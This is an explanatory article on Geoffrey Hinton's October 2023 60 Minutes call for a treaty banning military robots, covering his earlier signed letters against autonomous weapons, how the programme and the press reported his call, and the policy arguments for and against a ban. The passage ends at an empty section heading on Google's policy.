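# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 call on 60 Minutes for a ban on military robots

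## Before the interview: Hinton and the campaign against autonomous weapons, to October 2023

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's artificial intelligence (AI). On 8 October 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with him, which CBS News (2023) published as *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton*. The narrator said that Hinton wanted a world treaty to ban military robots. Campaigners had by then been asking for such a treaty for ten years, and Hinton had supported them for almost as long.

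A neural network is a program, loosely modelled on the brain, that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Hinton took up the idea as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when few researchers believed in it. According to *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), Google bought the company he had built with two of his students for $44 million in 2013, and he stayed with Google for ten years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google, explaining in a message reproduced in International Business Times UK's *Putin, others can use AI to manipulate wars warns godfather of AI* that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google".

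### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it. Most military robots are not autonomous weapons, because a person steers them or at least chooses what they hit.

Suppose an army wants to destroy a truck on a road some way behind the front. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone watches the road through its camera, decides that the truck is military and guides the weapon onto it. As long as the radio link holds, the pilot can break off the attack if a school bus pulls up alongside.

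A drone with terminal guidance needs a pilot until the last part of its flight. The pilot finds a target, such as a truck, and marks it on a screen. Software then tracks the truck and steers the drone into it, even if jamming has cut the pilot's link to the drone. The pilot has still chosen the target, but may no longer be able to call off the attack.

When a drone picks its own target, the crew sends it to a stretch of road with a description of what to attack, such as any truck of a certain shape. Software compares the camera footage with the description, and the drone attacks when the two match. The crew has chosen an area and a type of target, but nobody has looked at the particular truck and decided to destroy it.

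A ban on autonomous weapons would normally cover only drones that pick their own targets. The campaign's best-known text, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), gives the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet pre-defined criteria. It explicitly excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". By the same test, the ban would not cover terminal guidance, because the software only carries out a person's choice of target.

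In practice the distinction is smaller than the example suggests. *Killer robots are the future of warfare* (Dawes, 2023) described the loitering munitions then in use in Ukraine, which hover until a target appears and then crash into it. They could recommend an attack, but an operator had to start it. The head of the company that makes one of them, the Switchblade, said the technology to make it fully autonomous was already within reach. Other machines in Ukraine, called "drone hunters", already tracked and disabled incoming drones with no operator involved. These are autonomous weapons by the definition above, but they target machines, and the campaigners are most troubled by the killing of people.

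Campaigners and the United States also disagree about how much a person must do. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", which broadly means that a person understands and decides each use of force. A US Defense Department directive, updated on 25 January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Dawes cites Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who argues that this is a weaker requirement, since in some cases the appropriate level could be little or none. Two governments could therefore both promise human control and mean different things by it, which matters when drafting a treaty.

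### The campaign and its letters, 2013 to 2017

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched in London in April 2013 and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. Reaching Critical Will's *Start International Talks on Killer Robots* (2013) lists the British group Article 36 and Mines Action Canada among the coalition's early members. Another founding member was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which scientists, lawyers and ethicists had formed in 2009.

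ICRAC organised the first large statement by people who build such technology. On 16 October 2013 its chairman, Noel Sharkey, announced that 272 computing experts from 37 countries had signed it. The full text, which Sauer posted as *The Scientists' Call*, calls for a ban on developing and deploying weapons "in which the decision to apply violent force is made autonomously". The signatories argued mainly that there was no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets or judge an attack's proportionality well enough to meet the laws of war. They also feared that nobody could be held to account for what such weapons did, and that the algorithms of opposing sides might interact in ways that start or widen a conflict. Armies would still want autonomy, they explained, because it offered faster reactions and weapons that keep working when communications fail.

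*Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (Sharkey, 2013) lists Hinton first among the signatories it highlights. He also contributed a sentence saying that AI could improve people's lives and that researchers should push for its good uses "by supporting a ban on autonomous weapons systems". The *60 Minutes* interview came almost exactly ten years later.

At the time of the statement, there were no international talks on the subject. The Human Rights Council had debated a UN report in May 2013, and France was about to propose the topic to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty bans or restricts particular weapons, such as those that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its members add rules on new kinds of weapon as separate protocols; an earlier one bans lasers designed to blind. The 128 states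 that now discuss autonomous weapons under the treaty decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others support. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Manifestos and open letters* (2018) dates the first informal meetings on autonomous weapons to 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017 to work out possible rules. Few national delegations had anyone with technical knowledge of AI or robotics, so the researchers' letters carried more weight than petitions usually do.

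The 2015 letter was the largest. Its organisers released it on 28 July at the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, a leading research meeting. The 2013 statement had focused on what robots could not do, while the 2015 signatories worried about what would follow if the weapons worked well. They argued that autonomous weapons need no rare or costly materials, so once a major power built them, every army could mass-produce them and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories also had a professional self-interest, since they did not want weapons to turn the public against AI, and they pointed to the chemists and biologists who had backed the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. They called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word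 "offensive" leaves room for defensive systems, presumably including something like the Ukrainian drone hunters.

Hinton signed this letter too. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, a reprint with part of the signatory list, includes him among the AI researchers, affiliated with the University of Toronto and Google. The same list includes LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The total later passed 34,000, but most signatories were not specialists. In an earlier count by Stop Killer Robots (2015), 2,981 of 20,171 were AI or robotics researchers.

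Two more letters, with different requests, followed in 2017. In August, founders of AI and robotics companies wrote to the CCW on the day its expert group had been due to meet for the first time. The meeting had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their UN contributions. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) implores governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" and never uses the word "ban", although the press release did. Morris (2017) noted the difference at the time and called the letter itself "more circumspect". The Future of Life Institute's list of signatories now includes Hinton as the founder of DNNresearch, the company that Google had bought, but an earlier list kept by Stop Killer Robots (2017) does not, so he probably added his name after publication.

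Hinton did co-write, with four others, the letter sent to Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, on 2 November 2017, shortly before the expert group's postponed meeting (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017, *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*). They asked Canada to become the twentieth country to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and to work with other states on "a new international agreement" to establish it. They wrote that weapons that remove meaningful human control from the choice of targets lie on the wrong side of "a clear moral line". Their model was the Ottawa Treaty against landmines, which a Canadian foreign minister had set in motion in 1996 and which states negotiated outside the CCW. More than 650 people added their signatures. An Australian letter with the same demand came out at the same time (The Conversation, *Dear Prime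 Minister*).

In the Canadian letter's press material, Hinton repeated word for word the sentence he had given ICRAC in 2013. His support had been steady, but he had so far put very little of his own thinking about these weapons on record.

### Hinton's own account, and the appeal of October 2023

Hinton had distanced himself from the military before the campaign began. In the 1980s he was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, when the Defense Department paid for most AI research in the United States, and he then moved to Canada. The New York Times article on his departure from Google, which The San Juan Daily Star reprinted in May 2023, says he moved because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. A May 2018 Times article, quoted by pbokelly (2018) in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google*, says he left "in part" for that reason, which is the safer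 version. The 2023 article adds, in the reporter's words, that he was deeply opposed to the use of AI on the battlefield, to what he called "robot soldiers".

During 2023 Hinton began to speak about the subject at greater length. In an interview that CBS (2023) dates to 25 March, Brook Silva-Braga asked him whether AI much smarter than people could be a danger to humanity. Hinton agreed that it was a concern, but turned to politics. He was not confident that President Putin would use AI in ways that help people, and said, "I think if Putin had autonomous lethal weapons he'd use them right away." Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year earlier. Hinton said he was worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible".

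By May, Hinton had made the remark part of a larger argument. He said Putin would not hesitate to make highly intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians, and that to make them good at it "you don't want to micromanage them"; you would let them work out how to do it. This connects autonomous weapons to his fear of losing control of AI. An army that wants an effective robot soldier has a reason to give it goals and let it choose the means, and Hinton thought machines choosing their own means were the most dangerous thing about AI generally. He made the connection again that month, when he spoke of the difficulty of keeping AI beneficial in a world with "bad actors who want to build robot soldiers that kill people", according to MIT Sloan.

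By May 2023, Hinton had also suggested that a global agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention might be a good first step, according to WCCB Charlotte's news story *4 Dangers That Most Worry AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*. That convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapon and provides for inspections to check compliance.

In late June he spoke at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto, and listed "battle robots" among six risks of AI, ranging from bias to human extinction. *Six Areas of Concern from the 'Godfather of AI'* (Hall, 2023) quotes him as saying that they would be nasty even without superintelligence or intentions of their own, because they would make it much easier for the rich to invade poor countries. This time he compared the treaty he wanted to the Geneva Conventions, according to CTV News' *Godfather of AI shares 6 ways the tech might harm humans*.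 The Conventions mostly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians and do not outlaw a class of weapon, so they are a looser comparison than the Chemical Weapons Convention. He wanted an agreement soon but was not hopeful. Defence departments were going to build the robots, he said, and "I don't see how you can stop them doing it".

Before *60 Minutes* reported his call in October 2023, Hinton had signed calls for a ban in 2013 and 2015, helped write a demand for an international agreement in 2017, and suggested a treaty at least twice in the preceding five months. He was selective about what he signed, and Prakash notes that he did not sign the March 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs. His argument had changed by 2023. The earlier texts rest on the laws of war and the risk of an arms race, while Hinton in 2023 talked about aggressors and about machines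 that decide their own course of action. Reporters mostly paraphrased his treaty suggestions of May and June, so the signed letters are the firmest evidence of what he wanted banned.

On 5 October 2023, three days before the broadcast, the demand for a treaty gained its most prominent backers so far. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms, and described the targeting of humans by machines as a moral line that must not be crossed. For all other autonomous weapons, they proposed restrictions instead of a ban. These would limit where, when and for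 how long an army may use the weapons, the kinds of target and the amount of force, and would require that people can supervise the weapons and switch them off in time.

This is narrower than what Hinton had signed in 2013, and perhaps easier for armies with automatic defences to accept. Stop Killer Robots had also narrowed its demand. Its article *2024 Nobel laureate in Physics raises concerns about killer robots* credited him with endorsing a law to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, although the letters it listed had asked for a ban.

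In response to the appeal, Stop Killer Robots (2023) wrote that most of the states in the talks already supported negotiating new rules, but that a small number had blocked progress. In August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric were still asking for negotiations to begin, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

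## October 2023: what the programme said, and in whose words

The interview ran for 13 minutes, according to 60 Minutes' *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* (2023). Military robots come up twice, both times in narration by Scott Pelley, who interviewed Hinton. Hinton never mentions robots, weapons or a treaty on screen.

### The transcript

The first passage comes about four-fifths of the way through. Hinton has just praised AI's prospects in health care, and Pelley asks him what the risks are. In CBS News' transcript, Hinton names one, "a whole class of people who are unemployed and not valued much" because machines now do their work. Pelley then lists in narration "other immediate risks" that worry Hinton: fake news, unintended bias in employment and policing, and "autonomous battlefield robots". He does not explain what such a robot is or how seriously Hinton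 takes it compared with the other risks.

The list is probably a fair summary, because Hinton had publicly raised most of its items that year. In May he named fake news, job losses and bias (PBS, *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*). In June he spoke of lethal autonomous weapons that "you're going to see very soon" (CTV News, *Job losses and killer robots*), so "immediate" fits his view of the timing.

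After the list, the conversation moves to a different danger. Pelley asks for a path that ensures safety, Hinton says he cannot see one that guarantees it, and they discuss whether machines might take over from humanity. The narration returns to remedies only near the end. According to Pelley, Hinton has no regrets but says now is the moment for experiments to understand AI, for government regulation and for "a world treaty to ban the use of military robots".

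Pelley reports the call for a ban with "he says" and does not quote Hinton. There is little reason to doubt that Hinton wanted a treaty, given what he had already signed, but the exact words are the programme's, so little can be inferred from them. The first passage refers to "autonomous" battlefield robots and the second only to "military robots". Read literally, the second would outlaw remotely piloted drones and bomb-disposal robots. The 2015 letter that Hinton signed explicitly exempted remotely piloted drones, so he almost certainly meant autonomous weapons.

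His closing remarks are easy to misread for a similar reason. Hinton says on screen that humanity may be at a turning point, when it has to decide "whether to develop these things further". He is talking about AI in general, because he goes on, "These things do understand", which is what he has been saying about chatbots for most of the interview. A viewer could think he means military robots because the programme's editors put these remarks straight after the treaty and a comparison with the atomic scientist Robert Oppenheimer.

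### Versions and retellings

The transcript on CBS's website is of an updated version of the story, which CBS News posted as a video on 16 June 2024 under the original title. Coconote's *Exploring AI with Jeffrey Hinton*, a machine transcript of the 2023 broadcast, shows that CBS changed little. Hinton's age changes from 75 to 76, and "this past April" becomes "last year". The machine transcript contains errors, such as Pelley worrying about AI systems becoming "benevolent", but its sentences on battlefield robots and the treaty match CBS's text word for word.

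CBS does not appear to have published a longer cut or separate clip in which Hinton calls for the ban himself. CBS News later reissued the interview as a *60 Minutes* Archive video but did not describe it as an extended version. The crew did record more than the programme used. CBS News' accompanying article, *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, quotes Hinton as recommending "quite a lot of awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread", a remark in neither version of the broadcast. He may well have asked for a treaty in footage that CBS has kept, or in conversation off camera. Until CBS releases such a recording, nobody outside the programme can compare Pelley's paraphrase with what Hinton said.

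The accompanying article also leaves out the treaty to ban military robots. It lists autonomous battlefield robots among Hinton's worries but gives only two of the broadcast's three proposals: experiments to understand AI and laws to make sure that people use it ethically.

Other accounts left out the treaty. The University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI*, which U of T News published on 11 October, concentrates on the existential threat from large language models and does not mention robots, weapons or a treaty. Marcus and Downes, who each wrote their own replies into the transcript, also omitted the treaty. Downes's *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* borrowed Marcus's format and kept almost nothing but the dialogue. Only the narration mentions the treaty, so any account that keeps to Hinton's own words omits it.

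Fortune reported the call for a ban in different terms. Two days after the broadcast, Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, wrote that Hinton "called for governments to commit to not building battlefield robots". Pelley had spoken of a treaty banning the use of such robots, whereas Hogg wrote of a commitment not to build them, which might or might not take the form of a treaty. Hogg also did not mention that the call came in Pelley's narration, so the sentence reads as though Hinton had made the appeal on air.

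Hogg also changed the timing of the risks, calling unemployment Hinton's biggest worry "right now" and placing the military worry "in the longer run". Hinton had mentioned unemployment first but had not ranked it, and Pelley had listed the robots among the immediate risks. The error makes the ban look less urgent than it did in the broadcast.

### A ban on use, a ban on building and a pledge

The difference between Pelley's wording and Hogg's would matter a great deal in a real agreement if, for example, a state built ten thousand drones that pick their own targets but never launched one.

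A state that keeps drones in a warehouse has not broken a ban on their use. The best-known ban on use is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. According to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, it left states free to develop, produce and stockpile these weapons, and it has no system for verifying compliance. NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* adds that many governments reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy used gas first, so in effect the Protocol banned only first use. The state with the drones could make the same reservation and call them a deterrent.

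Nobody could catch this state breaking a ban on use until it went to war, and even then proof might be hard to find. Gas leaves chemical traces, but the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or the software chose the target, particularly if the army that launched it holds the only records.

A ban on using a weapon can still prepare the way for a stronger ban. Zanders (2025) argues in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the Protocol made chemical and bacterial warfare illegitimate and so laid the foundations for eliminating both kinds of weapon. Governments did not agree to give up biological weapons entirely until 1972, or chemical weapons until 1993.

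Under a ban on building, a state is in breach as soon as it makes its first drone. But the treaty would have to forbid more than building, or the state could stockpile drones it had bought abroad or made before the treaty took effect. For this reason, the 1972 convention on biological weapons covers development, production and stockpiling.

The main advantage of a ban on building over a ban on use is that inspectors have something to look for in peacetime. With drones, however, the forbidden part may be software. The same aircraft, with the same camera and processor, could need a pilot for every attack or choose its own targets, depending on the program the army loads. Inspectors counting drones in a warehouse would not know which kind they were. They would have to examine the code, and the army could replace it after they left. A ban on building would forbid more than a ban on use, but this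 kind of autonomous weapon would be much harder to police than a stock of nerve gas.

If the agreement is only a pledge, the outcome depends on what this government has promised. A treaty binds every state that joins, normally even after a change of government, whereas a pledge is usually a political promise that the next government can drop. If the state has promised not to build autonomous drones, the warehouse violates that promise, but other states have no treaty to invoke and no right to send inspectors. If it has promised nothing, they can only complain. A pledge is quicker to make, though, because one government can make it without waiting for the others.

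Hinton's record doesn't show whether he wanted to ban military robots altogether or only their use. In 2013 he signed a scientists' statement opposing both the development and deployment of autonomous weapons, which would rule out even keeping them in storage. In 2023 he compared the agreement he had in mind first to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans stockpiles, and then to the Geneva Conventions, a looser model. Pelley may not have meant anything precise by "the use of" either, since people often speak of banning the use of something when they mean getting rid of it.

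### The comparison with Oppenheimer

The programme compared Hinton's situation to Oppenheimer's, in which pledges and bans were also at issue. "He reminded us of Robert Oppenheimer," Pelley says, describing a man who invented the atomic bomb, then campaigned against the hydrogen bomb and "found the world beyond his control". The first remark most naturally means that Hinton struck the programme's makers as similar to Oppenheimer. It could also mean that Hinton mentioned Oppenheimer to them, but he does not do so on screen.

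In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists advising the US government on whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "super". Its report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) recommended against it. Oppenheimer and five colleagues signed an annex stating, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." They wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did.

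The other two signatories, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a "solemn pledge" not to develop it. They thought this could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to explode a bomb to be sure of its design, and other countries would very probably detect the explosion. A test flight in which an autonomous drone's software picks the target can look like any other test flight, so a pledge about drones would have to rest far more on trust.

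"Campaigned" overstates what Oppenheimer did in 1949, which was to give confidential advice. In the 1970s, Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* still described the report as recently declassified. Oppenheimer did not oppose all nuclear weapons, and the same report urged the government to intensify its work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. Hogg missed this distinction in likening Hinton's warning to Oppenheimer's efforts to stop world leaders "from developing nuclear weapons".

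Given that distinction, the comparison does lend some support to a ban on one class of weapon. Oppenheimer thought a country could keep working in a field while refusing to make a particular weapon from it. Hinton took a similar position in the broadcast. He did not regret his work on AI and expected it to do great good in medicine but, by Pelley's account, wanted military robots banned.

But the reasons for refusing were different. The committee objected to the hydrogen bomb because there was no limit to its explosive power and any use of it would kill enormous numbers of civilians. Campaigners object to an autonomous drone destroying even a single truck, because no person decided to destroy it. The committee could also point out that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseen use outside war, so civilians would lose nothing if it were given up. Software that recognises trucks is also useful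 in driverless cars, so a ban on autonomous weapons would have to separate the weapon from the civilian technology inside it.

The comparison is no evidence that a ban would succeed. President Truman overruled the committee, and the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. By then Oppenheimer had changed his mind. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, he did so after Edward Teller's work in 1951 showed that the bomb could be built, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build one. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, he denied that his opposition had ever been "unqualified and permanent" but admitted signing the words "should never be produced", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

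In 1949 he and his colleagues answered the fear that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb even if the United States did not. They wrote that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. A government that gave up autonomous drones would need similar confidence that its other weapons could counter an enemy that had kept them.

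## Late 2023 to 2025: responses, and the arguments for and against a ban

The two fullest replies to the interview came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued with Hinton about neural networks for about thirty years, and Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning. Both annotated the transcript, and they argued about whether chatbots understand anything. Marcus listed chatbots' mistakes, such as claiming that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks, and Downes answered that people make mistakes too.

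Marcus came closest to discussing weapons when he said he was "much more worried about bad actors deliberately misusing AI" than about machines taking over. He did not say who the bad actors were. Downes mentioned war only to say that it would matter if ChatGPT started a nuclear one. Commenters on Marcus's post discussed consciousness, media hype and Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, but not military robots.

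News coverage concentrated on the warning that machines might take over. BGR's *'Godfather Of AI' Says That AI Could Take Over* gave a date, "in just five years", although Hinton had said only that AI might reason better than people by then. Benzinga's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Calls For Decision To Protect Humanity* (2023) listed job losses, fake news and bias among his concerns but left out the robots, which came next in the programme's list. Fox News asked four commentators for their views, and they talked about unemployment, regulation, bad actors and research into reading an AI's internal workings. None mentioned the ban, although the article linked to a story about the Pentagon's plans for a fleet of AI drones. Fortune (2023) did report the call for a ban, under a headline about rogue AI.

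Stop Killer Robots does not appear to have responded to the broadcast. When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, the coalition published a statement on his support that cited the letters of 2013, 2015 and 2017 but not the interview. In the same statement, it credited its members' lobbying for the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which the General Assembly passed in December 2023. No government seems to have responded to Hinton, and there is no evidence that the interview influenced any later decision on these weapons.

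### Hinton's argument from the cost of invasion

Hinton kept returning to the subject, and by 2025 his main argument was that lethal autonomous weapons would make it easier for rich countries to invade poor ones. In remarks quoted in Briefly's *The godfather of AI says the tech is making war easier*, he said that rich countries are held back by "their citizens coming back in body bags". If robots did the fighting, he argued, dead robots would come back instead, and the public would mind much less. The arms industry would be delighted, he added, because the robots would be expensive to replace. He called the prospect of easier invasions his biggest worry about such weapons in a July 2025 podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*.

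Hinton's argument applies even if the robots make no mistakes. A robot army that spared every civilian would still make it easier for a government to invade another country, so better technology would worsen the problem he describes.

Hinton assumes that the deaths of its own soldiers are the main thing restraining a rich country from war. He has a point, since American support for the wars in Vietnam and Iraq fell as American deaths mounted. But governments also weigh money, sanctions, allies' reactions and the chance of losing, and those considerations remain when robots do the fighting. Deaths are also a much weaker restraint where voters cannot remove their leaders. Russia, for example, has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses.

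Robots would also have to replace soldiers throughout the war. An invader usually wants to hold what it has taken, which requires people at checkpoints and in offices for years. The United States lost fewer than 200 soldiers in Iraq by the end of the invasion in May 2003, and more than 4,000 during the occupation. Drones that hunt for targets would probably have saved few of those who died in the occupation. Even so, a government that expects a quick victory may not think that far ahead, and the prospect of a first month without casualties could be enough to persuade it to start a war.

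Remotely controlled weapons already keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, so it is not obvious how much difference autonomy would make. Suppose a government would invade its neighbour only if it expected to lose fewer than 1,000 soldiers. It expects to lose 3,000 with tanks and infantry, 800 with remotely piloted drones and 200 with autonomous ones. It would already invade with piloted drones, so autonomy would not change its decision. If its limit were 500, it would invade only with autonomous drones. Even before armed drones, some wars caused almost no casualties on one side. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing any of its own forces in combat.

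Autonomy would probably matter most in large wars. Piloted drones need trained pilots and a radio link that the enemy can jam. Hinton described swarms that coordinate among themselves and need no such link. These would let an army attack with more drones than its pilots could fly.

Cheap drones also help the country under attack. In remarks that Briefly quotes, Hinton said a $500 drone can now destroy a tank worth millions. An invader has to bring vehicles, fuel and troops across open ground, where the defender's drones can find them. Hinton's argument therefore works best if the robots that decide wars are expensive. He also signed a 2015 letter based on the opposite assumption, that autonomous weapons would be cheap enough for every army and warlord. Both assumptions could be true of different machines, but the cheaper the weapons are, the smaller a rich country's advantage over a poor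 one.

Even a successful ban on autonomous weapons would address only part of Hinton's worry, because it would leave remotely piloted drones legal, and those also keep the invader's soldiers out of danger. His argument supports a broader ban, closer to the one on "military robots" that the broadcast loosely described, and very few governments would consider that.

### The comparison with chemical weapons

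In April 2024 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted Hinton as saying that battle robots were "inevitably coming". He said that rules similar to the Geneva Conventions might follow, but only after very nasty things had happened, as with chemical weapons.

Hinton was no more hopeful in July 2025, when he told One Decision that Britain, the United States, Russia, China and Israel were all developing lethal autonomous weapons and that nobody was going to stop them. His "one hope" was that governments would react to the use of these weapons as they had reacted to gas after the First World War, with each giving them up if the others did. This is compatible with his 2023 call for a treaty, since he wanted one before a disaster but did not expect to get it.

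Treaties have made chemical warfare rare but have not ended it, so their history is less encouraging than Hinton made it sound. An international declaration of 1899 prohibited projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poison gas, but armies used gas in the First World War anyway. The Geneva Protocol followed in 1925, but it let governments keep their stocks. Hinton also said that the rules had worked and that nobody was using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but in May 2024 the US State Department had accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops.

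Governments do not always wait for a catastrophe before banning a weapon. They agreed to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before such lasers were in general use. Armies gave up little, because a blinding laser has few advantages over a rifle. Gas had also lost much of its value once soldiers had masks and the enemy could retaliate with gas. Autonomous weapons look far more useful than either, which may delay a ban even after a disaster. People might also disagree about whether an autonomous weapon caused the disaster, because a drone's wreckage may reveal little about how it was controlled.

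### Objections to a ban

The British government has held that existing law is enough. The laws of war already require an attacker to tell fighters from civilians and to hold back when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Weapons that cannot meet these rules are already illegal, and Britain sees no need to ban those that can. In published evidence to the House of Lords, a witness described this position and asked why Britain opposed a treaty against weapons it had said it would never use.

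Hinton recalled on One Decision that he and others had written to the British defence minister about ten years earlier to ask for regulation of lethal autonomous weapons. By his account, the first page and a half of the reply explained that the weapons were far off and that rules would be premature, while the rest explained that they could be very useful and that Britain might therefore not want to regulate them.

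One weakness of relying on existing law is that each government judges its own weapons, usually in secret, and a general duty to spare civilians leaves it a lot of room to be optimistic about how well its software will do so. A specific rule, such as requiring a person to approve every attack on people, would leave less room for this. The laws of war also cover how armies fight, not whether they should. The UN Charter forbids wars of aggression but has not prevented them, and robots could obey all the laws of war while carrying out the kind of invasion Hinton fears.

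A harder problem is that nobody may be able to check compliance, and Hinton's own remarks support the sceptics on this point. Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service who co-hosts One Decision, suggested a disarmament treaty for AI, modelled on nuclear treaties. Hinton replied, "I don't think we can do that." He said monitors would need access to a country's servers, which no country would grant because the monitors could then see everything. He was talking about AI in general, but the difficulty is much the same for the software in a drone.

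A February 2025 column in Business Standard proposes an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would have the power to impose sanctions on countries and companies. The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors look for uranium and large industrial plants, which targeting software does not require.

A treaty can work without inspections, but it is easier to violate secretly. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme for years after joining it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could require armies to record who approved each attack and to produce the records when another state complained, though this would probably catch careless armies more often than dishonest ones.

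Hinton also told Dearlove that nobody will stop developing AI because, unlike a nuclear weapon, it is mostly good. This is a weaker objection to banning a type of weapon. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and the German army used it as a poison gas in 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals by purpose, so a state may make chlorine to treat water but not to fill shells. A treaty could likewise allow image recognition but forbid connecting it to a weapon that attacks people without anyone's approval. Civilian uses do make cheating easier to hide, which makes a ban harder to verify.

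Some supporters of military AI say that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Jay Richards, of the Catholic University of America, endorsed Marks (2020), a book arguing that the United States has a moral duty to develop lethal AI. If the country refuses, Richards writes in his endorsement, its weapons will be "more rather than less likely" to kill non-combatants. Another House of Lords witness, quoted in a UK Parliament transcript, was more careful. The witness considered human control essential at present, but thought a weapon's capabilities and limits could be defined clearly enough for a commander to use it with a very low risk of error.

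The Nation's *When AI and Robotics Combine* casts doubt on machines' ability to identify targets. It cites a robot running Google's RT-2 software that misidentified a banana. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so that example is now weak evidence. Deciding whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer or somebody trying to surrender is much harder, and there is little public evidence of how well any weapon does it. Software errors also repeat, so a whole fleet of drones may make the same one on the same day.

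The better reply is that precision does not require autonomy, because terminal guidance can steer a drone accurately to a target that a person has chosen. To show that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, its opponents would need evidence that software is better than people at choosing targets as well as at hitting them.

Richards also argues that America's enemies will build the weapons anyway, so a country that holds back only leaves them better armed. This is a good argument against giving up autonomous weapons unilaterally. A treaty would bind rivals too, but whether they complied would depend largely on what they could gain by cheating. If autonomous weapons proved decisive in battle, cheating would bring a large gain with little chance of detection, so a government that trusted its rivals would be taking a serious risk. A partial ban reduces that risk, because an army that gave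 up autonomous attacks on people could still keep its automatic defences against missiles and drones.

### Accountability and dignity

Campaigners have two arguments that would hold even if the weapons never made a war more likely. One is that when an autonomous weapon kills civilians, there may be nobody to convict. To convict someone of a war crime, a court normally has to find that the person intended the harm or knowingly took the risk. If an autonomous drone destroys a bus full of civilians, the commander who launched it may not have meant to hit a bus, the programmers may not have known where the army would use their work, and the drone itself can't be punished.

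Governments could narrow this gap without a ban by making commanders answerable for launching weapons they do not understand. That works reasonably well if the weapon is predictable, but the less predictable it is, the less fair it seems to punish the commander for what it did, and the more likely a court is to acquit.

The other argument concerns dignity, and it applies even when the weapon hits its intended target. Stop Killer Robots speaks of "AI-enabled dehumanisation" and expects it to spread from war to policing and border control. The argument is that the decision to kill should be made by someone who has at least considered the victim as a person and could have refrained, not by software that matches a body to a description. That description can include anything a camera can see, such as skin colour or dress. Hinton touched on the same fear in May 2025, when RNZ (2025) quoted him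 on swarms of drones that kill people, "Maybe people of a particular kind".

A sceptic could correctly answer that a gunner who shells a map reference does not consider anyone either, but somebody still decided that this place, at this moment, was worth killing for. How much that decision matters is a moral question that greater accuracy would not settle. The argument applies to fewer weapons than the one about blame, since it gives no reason to ban a machine that only shoots down missiles.

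### Google's changed policy

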